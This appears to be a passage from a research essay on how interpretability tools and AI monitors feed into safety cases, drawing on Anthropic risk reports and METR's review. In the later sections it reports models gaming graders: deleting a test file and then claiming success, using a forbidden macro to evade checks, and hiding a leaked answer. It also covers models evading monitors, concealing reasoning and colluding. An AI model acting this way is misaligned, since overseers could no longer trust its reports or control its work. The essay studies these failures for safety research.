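Neither experiment fully tests the verbalizer, because the reconstructor can turn the word "penalty" into an effective steering vector whether or not the original description was accurate. In a stricter control, the researchers would make the same kind of edit to a claim they know to be false and check whether the behaviour still changes.

### Three tests of evaluation awareness

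To find out whether an NLA can detect unspoken evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used three methods to change how likely Opus 4.6 should be to suspect a test, then checked whether their measurement moved in the same direction.

For each transcript, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from the model's responses. A grader then counted the transcript as aware if at least one description referred to a test or benchmark. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

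The researchers first compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability, with transcripts from deployment. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees using the company's coding tool, the method flagged two, or 4%, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this as an approximate noise level, though with so few transcripts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Measured awareness of being tested was above 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any. Given the uncertainty in the noise level, a result just above 5% means little, but the 26% on SWE-bench Verified is much harder to dismiss.

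The second test used steering. The researchers subtracted Opus 4.6's activations on an ordinary prompt from those on a matched prompt stating that the model was being tested. Measured awareness rose when they added the resulting pattern and fell when they subtracted it. This held on all six evaluations they tried, including those where the model voiced no suspicion.

For the third test, Claude rewrote the user prompts in eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

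These results support a claim about direction. If measured awareness is higher on one evaluation than on another, the model is probably more suspicious there. They do not show that the measurement is calibrated, which would mean that a score of 20% corresponds to some definite level of belief. The score depends heavily on the number of tokens. If each description has a probability p of showing awareness, independently of the others, then:

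share of transcripts flagged = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here n is the number of tokens sampled. With p at 1%, sampling 10 tokens would flag about 10% of transcripts, 50 tokens would flag 39% and 200 tokens would flag 87%, although the model would be equally suspicious each time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their rule is arbitrary and that the score is best for comparing evaluations or conditions. In a safety case, the score could support a claim that one test is more realistic than another, but a score of 5% would not show that the model was unaware in the other 95% of transcripts.

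### Reading the text back

Two of these tests share a weakness. Real conversations and realistic prompts look less like tests to any reader. If the NLA recovered the text from the activation and made its own judgment about whether it looked like a test, its scores would change in the same way even if Opus 4.6 had not suspected a test. Activation oracles have the same text-inversion problem. The steering test is less vulnerable because the prompts stayed the same. But steering put a pattern associated with testing directly into the activations, and the NLA might describe that pattern whether or not it changed what Opus 4.6 believed.

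Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA is less able to make such inferences than the model itself would be if asked a follow-up question, because the verbalizer receives one activation and not the whole conversation. Researchers can also study a model whose evaluation awareness they have set up themselves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an activation oracle whether such a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last.

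Bauer and colleagues include a more direct test for text inversion in their benchmark. They give an oracle activations from identical words in different contexts and check whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that recovered only those words would give the same answer each time. But an oracle that also recovered the earlier context could pass, so the test rules out only the crudest kind of inversion.

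They also compared how well an oracle and a reader of the text could explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given only the final activation, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5. Given activations from the last 50 tokens, it scored 2.10, which was higher than Qwen3-8B scored from the full text. However, in an early experiment, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks with text instead of activations, and it did about as well as an oracle. They are not confident enough in that run to treat it as strong evidence.

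*Would this change your answer?* provides the most thorough comparison with a reader of the transcript. It investigated the causes of odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function's outputs in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the function's parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min". The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts of such behaviour and proposed edits to the prompt, then asked it how likely each edit was to change the behaviour. In some conditions, it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder before answering.

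None of the three tools improved Opus 4.8's predictions for either subject model. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings. Opus 4.8 used the tools, but the cases where they misled it or left out what mattered offset the cases where they helped. The NLA's descriptions nearly always covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

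This seems to conflict with the auditing game, where an NLA helped an agent find a hidden motivation. The reason may be that the Haiku variant concealed its motivation, so the transcript contained few clues to it, whereas a capable reader can often guess why a model misread a function. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests another explanation, that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in different circumstances. Either way, an NLA's description of a model's reasons should be treated as weak evidence until someone has changed the supposed reason and seen the behaviour change.

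### How sure an oracle should be

An auditor also needs to know which answers to trust when there is nothing to check them against. A calibrated interpreter would help, because answers it gave with 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence, using four oracles and the game of Taboo. The tests combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts to the subject and three wordings of the question to the oracle, for 6,000 samples per method and oracle. The oracles named the right word between 17% and 65% of the time.

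| Source of the confidence estimate | What the auditor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | Nothing more | No useful signal |
| The oracle's probabilities for five labels, from "very low" to "very high" | Nothing more | Some signal |
| The probability the oracle gave to its answer | Examples with known answers, to rescale it | After rescaling, about as good as repeated sampling |
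| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | Nothing more, though five known secret words help to tune it | Best calibrated for free-text answers |
| The oracle's probabilities for each of the 20 candidate words | The list of candidates | Best overall |

The first row shows the risk of relying on an interpreter's answer when asked whether it is sure. One oracle gave a right answer and a wrong answer about a model that was hiding the word "blue", and reported 100% confidence in both. Repeated sampling gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. On average, this oracle reported higher confidence when it was wrong.

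Scoring a list of candidates more than doubled the accuracy of some oracles and gave the best confidence estimates. This suits an auditor with a few specific hypotheses. But the method always picks a candidate, even if the model has no secret or its secret is not on the list. Every model in the experiment had a secret on the list, so Torrielli and colleagues measured how likely an answer was to be right when there was a secret to find. An auditor who does not know whether a model has a secret also needs to test the oracle on models without one, and see how confident it is in the secrets it wrongly names.

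### Training against invention

Developers can also try to train interpreters to invent less. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, do this by splitting the interpreter's work between two models. The first reconstructs the source text from an activation without seeing the auditor's question. The second answers the question from the reconstructed text alone, so anyone can see what the answer is based on. They sampled several reconstructions of each text and trained the first model to prefer those that kept the meaning, the details, and the names and numbers.

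The test used activations from short summaries of patients' notes. Interpreters trained to answer questions directly made up a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for the new method. The new method gave the right name in only 3% of cases and usually gave no name, which is much better for an auditor than a false one. A small Qwen model also did slightly better than Llama 3.1 8B at reconstructing text from Llama's own activations, so an interpreter does not need the subject model's weights for this task. But the method works by recovering the text, which the auditor of a transcript already has. It makes text inversion visible and reliable, but does not show that the activation contains anything beyond the text.

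Lek and colleagues changed the reward for an NLA instead. An ordinary reconstructor has to produce a single activation from a description, so its best guess is the average of all the activations that fit. Suppose four activations are equally likely and point north, south, east and west. A description that rules out east and west is informative, but it doesn't raise the verbalizer's reward, because north and south average to zero, just as all four do. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a blurred copy of the activation and has to restore the original. Ruling out east and west now helps with the reconstruction, so the reward rises.

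Flow-NLA was about as useful as an ordinary NLA and made fewer unsupported claims. The share of claims without support in the text fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, an open Swiss model. Most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues say that nothing in the new reward guarantees that a claim is true.

Dingeto proposes training the subject model so that a simple probe can always read certain facts from its activations. The probe can then check an interpreter's claims about those facts. In a very small model, Pythia-160M, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the training. Dingeto also rewrote descriptions to include false claims but still score well on reconstruction. The rewriting removed about 87% of the reconstruction penalty for the false claims, yet the probe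 still distinguished them from true ones 95% of the time. On an ordinary version of the model, the probe did no better than chance. The result is a strong argument against treating the reconstruction score as a test of truth. However, the developer has to choose the facts in advance, so the method can't check for an aim the developer hasn't thought of.

### Claims about motives

Most of these measurements test claims that somebody could check, and an interpreter that is accurate on those may not be accurate about motives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their study of confabulation covers only claims about the input text. Claims about motives might be fairly reliable, as claims about themes are, or they might be guesses that merely fit the theme, like the name of a chronicle that was not in the passage.

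Training on checkable claims could widen the difference in accuracy between those claims and the ones that can't be checked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, the judge that penalised false claims was told that claims about the model's inner state should "earn nothing and cost nothing". An auditor might notice that the autoencoder now made fewer mistakes about the text and come to trust its claims about motives too, although the judge had never corrected claims of that kind.

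The same paper includes a test that comes closer to motives. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete, such as finding a citation when the necessary information was missing. They kept the cases in which the model made up an answer without admitting it, and looked in the NLA's descriptions for signs that the answer was invented, such as a reference to "mock license records". On transcripts without a made-up answer, such signs appeared only about 1% of the time. The results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to use this test to compare NLAs. A careful reader could also have caught the model from the transcript, since nothing in it supplied the answer. But tests like this let researchers count errors in an interpreter's claims about something the model did not disclose.

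Outside checks are also more useful for testing findings than for testing clean reports, because researchers need a specific claim to check. The researchers could edit the word "rabbit" because the description contained it, and they could trace the answer 491 because the model had given it. When a description mentions no hidden motive, they have nothing to edit and no output to trace. They can run other methods on the same transcript, but those may also miss a hidden motive. The strength of such a description as evidence therefore still depends on the interpreter's detection rate, which researchers have measured mostly on planted motives.

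## How published safety cases have weighed such reports

A developer writing a safety case has to decide how much weight to give interpreters whose detection rates come mostly from tests with planted motives. An interpreter's report can be essential to the conclusion, support a conclusion that rests mainly on other evidence, or merely suggest hypotheses for people to check. Anthropic's 2026 risk reports contain examples of all three, and they give the most weight to interpreters that read transcripts rather than activations.

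### Doubts that could defeat an argument

Barrett and colleagues assess confidence in safety cases with Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method. Developers using it search for defeaters, which are doubts that could undermine the argument. They can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues want people outside the company to join the search with the explicit aim of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

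When a copied interpreter finds no hidden goal, one obvious defeater is that the copy shares its subject's blind spot. Another is that it inferred its whole report from the transcript. Barrett and colleagues rank defeaters by how much they would lower confidence, whether they would break the argument's logic, how likely they are to hold up, and how much work they would take to resolve. By these criteria, a developer should probably start with the doubt about the transcript, because a comparison with a text-only model can resolve it with little work. The shared blind spot could weaken the argument more, but resolving that doubt would require many deliberately flawed models.

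Their calculations also show how risky it is to make an interpreter's report a necessary step. They took a small fragment of a case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. For 95% confidence in the overall claim, each component needed 99.3%:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Suppose one of the seven components is a clean report, and the developer is only 90% confident in it. Confidence in the claim then drops to about 86%, and more work on the other six components can't raise it above 90%.

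Barrett and colleagues suggest that confidence might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim. If the claim could rest on either the clean report or a second argument, each trusted at 90%, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. Confidence in the overall claim would return to about 95%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, both would be wrong 5.5% of the time, and overall confidence would reach only about 91%. A second interpreter therefore adds much less confidence if it is closely related to the first.

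Barrett and colleagues tried getting the probabilities for such calculations from language models instead of human experts, using a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert estimates. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but related models can make the same mistake. Because their errors were correlated, Kohli's nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

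Feakins and colleagues object that one published safety case attaches evidence directly to its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim. A developer would make the same mistake by citing an NLA report that reveals no hidden goal as direct support for the claim that a model has none. The developer would also have to state how often the NLA detects such goals, which layers and tokens the auditors examined, and why a detection rate measured on other models should apply to this one.

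Feakins and colleagues also warn against "paper safety", in which the document merely rubber-stamps a decision. Their emphasis on the whole of development favours using interpreters during training, when a finding can still change the model. Anthropic did some of this with Claude Mythos Preview. By monitoring sparse-autoencoder features, it found training problems and sometimes fixed them, but it never used the features as a direct training signal. Doing so could have taught the model to avoid activating the features while keeping the behaviour they were meant to detect.

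### Four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 concerns the risk that the model would misuse its access inside an organisation, for example by altering the results of safety research. The same four claims appear in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published under the company's safety policy. The main worry is that the model might have a coherent misaligned goal, which it would pursue consistently across many kinds of work and try to hide.

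METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument. The table lists METR's March 2026 verdicts and the role of evidence from the model's internals in each claim.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim | Evidence from the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current training practices are relatively unlikely to produce a dangerous coherent misaligned goal | Sufficient | Agrees | Minor: earlier studies of similar models |
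| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such a goal in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees | One source among several |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such a goal from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain | Supporting |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | Significant issues | Agrees | None |

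For the alignment assessment, interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended study of the model, working by hand and with semi-automated tools. Anthropic thought this work would probably have caught a coherent misaligned goal that was active in many contexts. It did not expect the work to catch misbehaviour that arises only in contexts the researchers had not studied.

These are sensible limits on a clean report, but Anthropic did not give a detection rate. Even if "likely" meant an 80% chance of detection, a clean report could multiply the odds of safety by at most five.

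Anthropic said that studying the model's internals could not by itself rule out deception, just as neuroscience cannot yet rule out deception in humans. It looked for several kinds of evidence that pointed the same way. The safety case therefore draws on the interpretability work but does not rest on it alone. The NLA's findings about the replies in Russian and the answer 491 played an even smaller role, as hypotheses that researchers checked by other means.

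Anthropic also used the model's internals to improve its behavioural tests. It ran most of the tests its argument depends on twice, once normally and once while suppressing activation patterns that might lead the model to believe it was being tested. This produces evidence about behaviour that doesn't require trusting a description of an activation, but it doesn't establish whether the researchers suppressed the right patterns.

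### What METR accepted and doubted

METR read an unredacted version of the case and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It also agreed that the assessment had found no evidence of a dangerous coherent goal, but it was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden one.

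These verdicts are compatible. METR accepted that the assessment had produced a clean report, but doubted that the assessment had shown a high enough detection rate to make that report conclusive.

METR gave several reasons for this doubt. Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in tests inside and outside Anthropic, and the alignment assessment had missed some low-severity cases. In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although its equipment and its checks for cheating differed between the two. METR did not take such behaviour as a strong sign of a coherent goal, but thought that other, possibly more severe, misbehaviour might remain undetected.

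METR also wanted stronger tests of the model's ability to conceal its reasoning. Anthropic had mostly relied on prompting, and METR recommended fine-tuning models to reason about misaligned actions without revealing it. Preliminary results had suggested to METR that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring competently with its written reasoning turned off.

None of the disagreements METR lists is specifically about the interpretability work, though its doubts about the evidence as a whole apply to that work too. No outside party separately assessed Anthropic's estimate that it would probably have caught a coherent goal.

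METR paid more attention to the tests in which Claude models judged one another. Anthropic had set up honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, in which a model acting as a monitor could overlook misconduct by another instance of itself. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the grading, so Opus 4.6 was not grading its own work, but the two models could share a judgement about what counts as misconduct. Anthropic observed nothing concerning. METR objected that models can probably recognise such scenarios as artificial, and it did not find the results very informative without knowing how often Opus 4.6 did so and how this affected its behaviour.

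METR's advice to use several different language models concerned another kind of review. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.5 to examine the code for each of its reinforcement-learning environments, the automatically scored tasks on which it trains models, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each environment was to encourage a model to seek power or pursue goals far beyond the task. No rating was above 18. The scan failed on 4% of environments, and Anthropic then had people do a basic review of those.

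For important reviews like this one, METR recommended using several models and, ideally, human checks. This would reduce the risk that models collude or that a single system misses something important. Human checks may matter more than METR's wording suggests, because even models from rival companies often make the same mistakes.

METR raised another problem, which is particularly serious when the monitor is related to the model it watches. Anthropic had argued that a model would struggle to spread misaligned aims to other instances because monitors would see its messages. METR replied that a message capable of triggering misalignment in those instances might also affect a monitor that reads it, and so disable the check. An unrelated monitor would be less likely to respond to the same trigger, although a trigger that relied on training data common to both models could still work.

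METR said it was more confident in its overall conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Interpreters can't provide this kind of evidence, but it is available only after release, and a model could deliberately behave well for longer than a few weeks before causing harm.

The process also shows what an outside challenger can achieve. METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report and recommended its review of the version it first received. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones but kept its doubts about the model's ability to hide a goal. Anthropic could veto publication, a power METR wants to remove from future reviews, but it only required METR to word one minor point less revealingly.

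### Two pillars for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, assesses the same kind of risk for Claude Mythos Preview. It divides the argument into two pillars, corresponding to the two factors below:

probability of harm = probability that the model attempts it × probability that an attempt succeeds

Alignment evidence bears on whether the model would attempt harm, and evidence about monitoring and security bears on whether an attempt would succeed. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but higher than for its previous models.

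Interpretability has a smaller role in the alignment pillar than it had for Opus 4.6. The update has no separate section on white-box work, meaning investigations of the model's internals. In its discussion of earlier models, Anthropic says it is "further reassured" by the limited white-box work it has done, which is fairly light support.

The main argument is by elimination. Anthropic found that the model tended to act recklessly when it met obstacles, but found no sign of a coherent misaligned goal. Either the model had no further dangerous tendencies, or it hid them, or the assessment did not bring them out. Anthropic considered deliberate hiding unlikely because the model seemed poor at keeping secrets and at complex reasoning without writing it down.

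This argument relies on the model's written reasoning, though Anthropic says it has little confidence that any advanced model's reasoning text is a complete and accurate account of how it reasons. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that a model needs the text to reason in many steps. A model that leaves a topic out of its text can still think about it, but only as far as a single pass through its layers allows. Auditors can therefore search the text for slips without believing the model's explanation of itself.

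Anthropic had some evidence that this protection was weakening. In SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, Mythos Preview completed the secret task unnoticed in about 3.8% of runs with long written reasoning, versus about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic also found that a technical error had exposed the reasoning text to the scoring code in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. Rewards based on that text could have taught the model to keep some things out of it. Anthropic did not know how much the error had affected the final model.

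The update also uses self-reports more directly. Anthropic knew of gaps in its monitoring and asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses. Neither Mythos Preview nor earlier models mentioned the known gaps. Anthropic thought the models were unlikely to exploit the gaps competently without being told about them. The answers are some evidence for this, but a model that knew about the gaps and meant to exploit them would also have had good reason not to mention them.

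Anthropic measured evaluation awareness with an NLA but did not base its argument on the results. According to the model's system card, 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits showed awareness of being tested, though in most of these the model did not say so. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions, roughly 0.3% showed awareness. A probe for the same property agreed only weakly with the NLA.

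The risk update relies mainly on records of real internal use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. It also cites an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal patterns related to evaluation awareness. Misaligned behaviour increased modestly. The increase was mostly in cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, and the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Anthropic admits it has no direct evidence that this method would reliably expose misalignment that appears only in realistic situations.

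Anthropic's findings seem to justify the preference for real use. The most concerning behaviour in the early pilot came from internal work in complex settings, not from the company's evaluations. Anthropic had also tested its auditing process on a model trained to introduce bugs into code only after several sessions that used the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, although earlier exercises of this kind had succeeded. Monitoring did detect the model's harmful behaviour, and separate tools detected the data used to train it.

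### Relatives as monitors and graders

The monitoring pillar relies much more on an AI interpreter. After Mythos Preview acts inside Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 reads many of the transcripts, including Mythos Preview's reasoning, and flags suspicious ones. Opus 4.6 is a sibling interpreter that works only from text. Anthropic has other safeguards, such as limits on network traffic and human review of code, but for several kinds of sabotage, a large part of the argument depends on these monitors.

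Anthropic gives detection rates for them, which makes this evidence easier to weigh than the interpretability work. The table shows results for the version of the monitor that reads both prompts and responses and reasons before deciding.

| Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Attempts at secret tasks in SHADE-Arena, with written reasoning | 97% |
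| Secret tasks that Mythos Preview completed in a test closer to internal use | 93% |
| Transcripts from a difficult monitoring benchmark | 87% |
| The same benchmark, with long harmless text before and after | 32% |
| The best attack strategy devised by a human | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

With 97% detection and 1% false alarms, the monitor is 33 times as likely to clear a harmless transcript as one containing an attack. Against the best human strategy, it would clear nearly every transcript whether or not it contained an attack, so a clean report would be almost no evidence that a transcript was harmless. The safety case therefore depends on Mythos Preview not finding such a strategy. A three-week exercise in which a METR staff member attacked the system provides some evidence on whether it would. When models wrote the attacks, with differing amounts of detail about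 the best strategy, the monitor caught them in 14 of 15 groups.

Flags from this monitor go through a further automated stage before they reach a person. That stage removes about 95% of them, and a researcher receives about 30 summaries a week. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, four came through. Five transcripts are too few to give a precise rate, but the test covers the filtering stage, which a detection rate for the monitor alone would leave out. Anthropic also read some of the monitors' reasoning and judged it reasonably faithful, so its confidence in the monitors is based partly on their explanations of themselves.

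The update's section on limited opportunity for collusion addresses the risk that Claude models cover for one another. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from important settings. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by searching for particular text, or in other ways that did not depend on a model's score. They did not find many important misses or any warning signs of deliberate tampering with scores. Anthropic also repeated the honeypot tests with Opus 4.6 as the main grader, but acknowledged that the scenarios were few and probably not very realistic. The human review is stronger evidence because its sampling did not depend entirely on the models under suspicion.

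Such a review is much better at finding common failures than rare ones. Anthropic's monitors found dishonesty about reckless actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two completions per million. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 completions would have about a 0.2% chance of including any.

The two pillars could also fail together, since related models contribute to both. A version of Opus 4.6 monitored Mythos Preview's work and conducted many of the automated audit conversations, and Mythos Preview itself conducted others. Anthropic notes that models that rarely misbehave can help supervise others if their failures are independent. The update does not report a measurement of that independence, so a cautious reader would not multiply the two chances of failure to estimate the chance that both pillars fail.

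### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

The most striking white-box findings on Mythos Preview concern a grader that the model never mentioned. The NLA described the "No_macro_used" variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Other descriptions included speculation about what the grader would check.

In another training episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic found that the NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

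The transcripts are enough to establish the misconduct in both episodes. In one, the model used a macro after being told not to, and in the other it deleted the file. The NLA adds a possible motive, which could help developers decide whether to fix one faulty task or look for a wider habit of deceiving graders.

It is less clear how far to believe the account of the motive. Anthropic treats the recurrence of a concept in the descriptions as solid evidence that the activations represent that concept, and 10% of tokens is a high rate. But the instructions for the deletion task stated that most of the model's reward would come from making the failing tests pass. If the interpreter recovered this line from the activations, its descriptions could mention grading throughout, even if the model's choice had nothing to do with a grader.

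The sparse autoencoder provided only partial support. It showed a feature for self-aware rule-breaking when the model deleted the file, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspected the autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature. That is plausible, but it means no result from the autoencoder could have counted against the NLA's account. Anthropic also says it did not test whether the supposed awareness affected what the model did. Researchers could test this by removing the line about reward, or by suppressing the pattern associated with graders, and checking whether the model still deletes the file.

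The findings about the grader therefore suggest hypotheses. In the risk update, Anthropic bases its conclusion about the model's tendencies on behaviour seen in audits, user reports and monitoring. Anthropic describes the cover-ups as very rare and says it has no evidence linking them to a hidden misaligned goal.

In a third episode, Mythos Preview was under instructions not to read database records containing the answer to its task, but an overly broad search returned the answer. The model submitted that answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. It wrote down this plan, so the NLA's description of a cheating strategy added little to what the researchers could already read. The researchers also inferred that the search itself had been an accident, because no concerning features were active when the model wrote it. They may well be right, but the missing features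 are only weak evidence, especially since Anthropic explained another missing feature as a limitation of its autoencoders.

### A higher rating in August

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The company also disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports.

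A clean report is less reassuring when the starting risk is higher. In the earlier example, the good interpreter's clean report favours safety by 4.75 to 1. If the risk before the audit is 1%, a clean report lowers it to about 0.2%. If the risk starts at 5%, the same report lowers it to about 1.1%, which is still higher than the first model's risk before its audit. These percentages are invented, but they show why a developer whose models are becoming more dangerous can't keep citing the same interpreter in the same way. The safety case for a more capable model needs a higher detection rate or more support from other evidence.

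Putting that into practice requires stating explicitly how the parts of the argument combine. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes that in August Anthropic set out its misalignment model more formally than its models for automated research or for chemical and biological weapons. A formal model can take a measured detection rate as an input, which lets a reviewer see how much the conclusion changes if the rate is wrong.

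The August report also showed another way a clean record can mislead. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that was part of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. A monitor raises no flags on traffic it misses, so the record looks the same as if it had checked that traffic and found nothing wrong. Developers can guard against this by regularly inserting known bad transcripts and checking that they are flagged, as Anthropic did on a small scale with its five transcripts.

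Outside readers depend on the developer to disclose such failures. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the August report a moderately positive update, assuming that Anthropic is not silently omitting the worst. Outside assessors with access to confidential material can test that assumption better than the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. A similar statement would be useful alongside an interpreter's clean report, since the developer also chooses which interpreter results to publish.
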